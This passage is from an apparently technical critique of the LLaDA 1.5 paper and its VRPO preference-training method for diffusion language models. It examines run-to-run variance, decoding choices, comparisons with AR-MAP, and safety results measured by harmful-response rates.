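| GSM8K | 78.6 | 82.9 ± 0.6 | 81.4 to 84.3 |
| Math | 42.2 | 43.0 ± 0.3 | 42.2 to 43.8 |
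| GPQA | 33.3 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 33.1 to 38.3 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 52.0 ± 0.7 | 50.3 to 53.7 |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 42.3 ± 0.8 | 40.4 to 44.1 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 65.1 ± 0.9 | 62.8 to 67.4 |

The intervals for GPQA and MBPP include the starting model's score, and the lower end of the Math interval equals it. Only GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval show a clear gain. Zhu and colleagues write that the intervals lie entirely above the starting scores for most tasks, but this is true for only three of the six.

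The published LLaDA 1.5 scores are from a single run and are above the three-run mean on every benchmark in the table except Math. The average gain over the starting model is 2.9 points for the published run and 2.4 points averaged over all three runs.

These figures also show roughly how much scores vary by chance. The published run averages 54.0 and the three-run mean is 53.5, so the other two runs average about 53.2. That implies a standard deviation between runs of at least 0.5 points for the six-benchmark average. Two single runs with the same settings could easily differ by a point, and a gap of less than about 1.3 points between two configurations could be chance.

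By this standard, the 0.3-point gain from naive ELBO-DPO is indistinguishable from zero. VRPO's advantage over naive training is better supported. Using the mean of three VRPO runs, it is 2.1 points, about four times its standard error if naive runs vary as much as VRPO runs. But Zhu and colleagues report only one naive run, and because naive training is noisier, its results may well vary more.

The intervals reflect only the randomness of training, not the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 49.4 to 52.4 means LLaDA 1.5 solved five more problems than its starting model, 86 compared with 81.

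Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the runs for Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MT-Bench, because the judge adds its own variation. This is a reason to measure that variation. An increase of 0.1 on MT-Bench, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score changes when the same judge rates the same model again.

### Lower variance and higher scores

If high variance limits training, configurations with lower variance should score higher on the benchmarks. The columns below run from the highest score variance (2,183.7, with separate masks) to the lowest (1.0, with eight shared copies). Column headings give timesteps × masked copies per timestep.

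| Benchmark | 4 × 1, separate masks | 1 × 1 | 1 × 4 | 2 × 2 | 4 × 1 | 8 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.0 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Math | 42.4 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | 35.9 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | 47.0 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 65.8 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
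| Average of the six above | 52.4 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 15.6 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| AlignBench | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

Among the five configurations with shared masks, the average score rises each time the variance falls. This order would be unlikely by chance, even though several of the individual gains are too small to trust. For example, going from four copies to eight adds 0.4 points, but the single run with four copies scored 53.6, slightly above the 53.5 average of three runs with eight copies. A developer with limited compute could reasonably use four copies.

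The benchmark gains are not proportional to the reductions in variance. Going from one masked copy at one timestep (1 × 1) to four copies at one timestep (1 × 4) cuts the score variance sixfold and takes four times the compute, but adds only 0.1 points. Spreading the four copies over four timesteps adds another 1.6 points, which supports the rule of one masked copy per timestep.

The run with separate masks is the clearest exception. Its score variance is about 1,000 times that of the shared version with the same budget, yet its average is only 1.2 points lower, and it beats two of the shared configurations. It also has the highest Arena-Hard score, 15.6. Its worst result is on HumanEval, where it scores below the starting model.

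Gradient variance explains some of this, because sharing masks reduces it only about fourfold. But it can't be the full explanation, because the run with separate masks also beats 1 × 4, even though 1 × 4 has less than half the gradient variance.

Zhu and colleagues respond that benchmark scores depend on both optimization, meaning how well training reduces its loss, and generalization to new tasks. VRPO improves optimization, while generalization depends on factors that are hard to control. They suggest that separate masks may show the model more diverse data patterns, which could help on some tasks.

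The general point is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one can blame generalization whenever a low-variance run scores poorly. The specific suggestion is weak, since both versions give the policy the same number of masked copies.

Another possible explanation is that separate masks push the model further from the reference. With separate masks, the weight on each pair stays near 0.5 after the model has learned it, so training keeps changing the model. This could make its answers more like the chosen responses, which might raise its scores from a judge, while making its code worse. But if either this or greater diversity were the cause, separate masks should also help on Arena-Hard with a budget of one. They scored lower there than shared masks, 11.9 compared with 13.5.

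Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a score near 15% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, roughly the size of the difference. Chance is therefore the simplest explanation for the score of 15.6. Running each version several times would show whether that explanation is right.

### Decoding settings

Zhu and colleagues tuned the decoding separately for each model and benchmark and reported the best score. They tried five answer lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and five block lengths, from 8 to 128 tokens, as well as decoding without blocks, which allows 27 combinations. Picking the best of many test scores overstates the performance a user should expect, though here it helps both models.

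LLaDA 8B Instruct and LLaDA 1.5 used the same final generation settings only on Arena-Hard and AlignBench. On GPQA, LLaDA 8B Instruct generated answers of 64 tokens in a single block, while LLaDA 1.5 generated 256 tokens in blocks of 16. Part of LLaDA 1.5's gain on GPQA may therefore come from the extra room to reason, or from preference training having made longer answers useful.

Zhu and colleagues also compared LLaDA 8B Instruct and LLaDA 1.5 under the same decoding method on three benchmarks. Diffusion sampling remasks tokens at random, while low-confidence remasking keeps the most confident predictions. Each cell gives the LLaDA 8B Instruct score first.

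| Decoding method | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion sampling | 53.2 → 55.7 | 12.2 → 17.1 | 55.2 → 59.4 |
| Low-confidence remasking | 69.4 → 70.3 | 49.4 → 47.0 | 62.2 → 60.1 |
| Block by block | 78.6 → 83.3 | 47.6 → 52.4 | 61.7 → 66.2 |

LLaDA 1.5 is better in seven of the nine comparisons. The exceptions are HumanEval and IFEval under low-confidence remasking. That was the starting model's best decoding method on both benchmarks, so a user who kept it when upgrading to LLaDA 1.5 would see both scores fall.

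Choosing the decoding method separately for each model did not inflate the reported gains on HumanEval and IFEval. If both models used block-by-block decoding, the gain would be 4.8 points on HumanEval instead of the reported 3.0, and 4.5 points on IFEval instead of the reported 4.0.

The comparison with naive ELBO-DPO is less certain. Zhu and colleagues list the settings chosen for LLaDA 8B Instruct and LLaDA 1.5, but not for the naive model or the ablation runs. If the naive model used settings chosen for another model, its scores may be too low.

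An outside evaluation confirms the gain in mathematics but not the one in coding. In *A2D*, a paper on the safety of diffusion language models, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) scored both models in three broad areas. LLaDA 1.5 scored higher in mathematics (46.9 against 41.4) but slightly lower in general ability (66.4 against 66.6) and coding (32.0 against 32.6).

### Results on open preference data

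Nobody outside the project can repeat the main experiment exactly, because its 350,000 preference pairs are internal. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained on Math Step-DPO 10K, a public set of about 10,000 mathematics preference pairs.

| Benchmark | LLaDA 8B Instruct | Naive ELBO-DPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| Math | 42.2 | 42.1 | 42.6 |

VRPO gained 0.2 and 0.4 points over the starting model. In the main experiment, the standard deviations between runs were 0.6 and 0.3, so these gains are too small to distinguish from no change. On GSM8K, VRPO's 1.7-point advantage over naive training is more noteworthy, though variance reduction seems to have prevented harm there more than it improved the model.

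The short training may explain the small gains. One pass over 10,000 pairs at 64 pairs per batch takes about 156 updates, compared with about 5,470 in the main run, and the learning rate was just as low. The internal data also contained about 49,000 pairs for mathematics and some chosen responses from stronger models. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

### Missing comparisons

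Some of LLaDA 1.5's gains may come from imitating stronger models, which wrote some of the chosen responses. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone would show how much of the improvement depends on comparing them with rejected ones.

The naive run can partly substitute for a purely supervised run. If it used the same data and the same supervised loss, its small average gain suggests that exposure to good responses was not enough to produce a larger one. But its noisy preference updates may have canceled some of the benefit of imitating those responses, which would not happen in a purely supervised run.

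The published experiments also don't compare LLaDA 1.5 with a naive run that uses the same compute. With the compute needed for eight masked copies, a developer could use one copy and go through the data eight times, drawing new masks on each pass. The model would still see eight masked copies of every response, but it would update after each one instead of averaging them first. The developer could also collect eight times as many preference pairs. Either option might do worse than VRPO, for example because repeated passes can lead to overfitting.

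Zhu and colleagues compare configurations with the same budget of four copies. These comparisons isolate the benefit of spreading copies over timesteps and sharing masks, but they don't show that a larger budget is the best use of additional compute.

Zhu and colleagues also did not tune the learning rate or other hyperparameters for any configuration. Noisy gradients may need a lower learning rate or a larger batch. Trying a few learning rates for naive ELBO-DPO would show whether its settings cause part of its disadvantage.

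### AR-MAP and VRPO on other models

*Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for diffusion language models, lists VRPO among its baselines and describes it as the recipe behind the LLaDA 1.5 release. Comparisons with the released LLaDA 1.5 reflect both VRPO and the model's internal training data, so they don't isolate the effect of VRPO. A better test is to train another model separately with VRPO and with ordinary DPO.

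Lin and colleagues did this in *AR-MAP*, the method that trains an autoregressive model with DPO and transfers the scaled parameter changes to a related diffusion model. They used the diffusion models SDAR-8B (derived from Qwen3-8B) and Dream-7B (derived from Qwen2.5-7B). Their VRPO runs used eight timesteps, with one masked copy at each, and shared masks. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

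| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR, before training | 90.3 | 72.2 | 31.3 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 48.3 | 57.1 |
| SDAR, DPO | 90.4 | 72.6 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| SDAR, SimPO | 90.4 | 70.8 | 51.8 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| SDAR, VRPO | 91.6 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 65.6 | 55.3 | 70.3 |
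| SDAR, AR-MAP | 90.8 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 66.4 | 55.8 | 72.2 |
| Dream, before training | 79.6 | 44.4 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 27.9 | 40.1 | 50.0 |
| Dream, DPO | 82.8 | 45.0 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 49.0 | 42.9 | 58.7 |
| Dream, AR-MAP | 82.4 | 47.2 | 75.7 | 84.6 | 62.0 | 43.8 | 65.9 |

AlpacaEval consists of open-ended user requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. VRPO raised Dream's Arena-Hard score to 81.8, compared with 71.2 for DPO and 84.6 for AR-MAP.

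VRPO beat DPO by an average of 3.6 points on SDAR. This is the closest thing to independent confirmation that VRPO improves on ordinary DPO for diffusion models. The advantage was largest on AlpacaEval (8.8 points), Arena-Hard (7.0) and TruthfulQA (4.8), while DPO was slightly better on IFEval. But Lin and colleagues don't describe how their DPO runs estimated likelihoods, how many masked copies they used or whether the policy and the reference shared them, so the average gain can't be attributed to any one part of VRPO.

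AR-MAP beat VRPO by another 1.9 points on SDAR. Most of this lead comes from the two judge-scored benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On the other four, the average difference is 0.4 points, and VRPO scores higher on GSM8K.

The judge-scored results need caution. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare each model with its version before training and counted ties as wins, so a model compared with itself should win at least half the time. Before training, however, SDAR scores only 31.3% on AlpacaEval and 41.1% on Arena-Hard, so either the judge favored one position in the prompt or the opponent was a different model. Either way, these percentages are not comparable with the Arena-Hard scores of 10 to 16 in the LLaDA 1.5 experiments.

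AR-MAP also depends heavily on the scaling factor. For SDAR, Lin and colleagues used a factor of 2 for mathematics, 3 for IFEval and TruthfulQA, and 4 for open-ended requests. Raising the factor for mathematics from 2 to 3 cut GSM8K accuracy from 90.8% to 60.4%. Their search, which used 4,096 training pairs, found the factor with the best test score in 11 of 12 cases.

A developer should run this search instead of copying a default. The example commands in Lin and colleagues' code repository use a factor of 6 for both SDAR and Dream, which is higher than any factor they chose in the paper.

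### Instruction following and safety

Zhu and colleagues group IFEval, Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MT-Bench as alignment benchmarks. These measure whether a model follows instructions and whether a judge rates its answers highly, but not whether it refuses harmful requests. In *AR-MAP*, the judge is prompted to rate only how well an answer addresses the question, even if the answer is harmful. A model could raise its score on such a test by complying with more harmful requests.

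Safety was also a minor part of LLaDA 1.5's training data, and Zhu and colleagues warn that their models may still produce biased or harmful content. Jeung and colleagues found that, averaged over several kinds of attack, LLaDA 8B Instruct produced harmful responses 60.2% of the time and LLaDA 1.5 did so 58.4% of the time. The preference training that raised the benchmark scores therefore made almost no difference to safety.

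They then trained both models and Dream on safety data using several methods. Their own method, A2D, teaches the model to predict end-of-text tokens wherever harmful text would otherwise appear. The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses, so lower is better.

| Added safety training | LLaDA 8B Instruct | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 58.4 | 40.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.3 | 60.1 | 59.2 |
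| VRPO | 21.6 | 48.6 | 22.7 |
| A2D | 6.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |

Training with VRPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses made two of the three models much safer and preserved their other abilities. LLaDA 8B Instruct's mathematics score fell from 41.4 to 40.5 with VRPO, compared with a fall to 30.1 with supervised fine-tuning. VRPO had much less effect on LLaDA 1.5, for unclear reasons, and A2D was far more effective than VRPO on all three models.

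These are averages of three runs, so the large differences are unlikely to be chance. They show that VRPO can improve safety when the preference pairs are about safety, and can improve it more than supervised training on the same topic. Jeung and colleagues did not include naive ELBO-DPO, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the variance.
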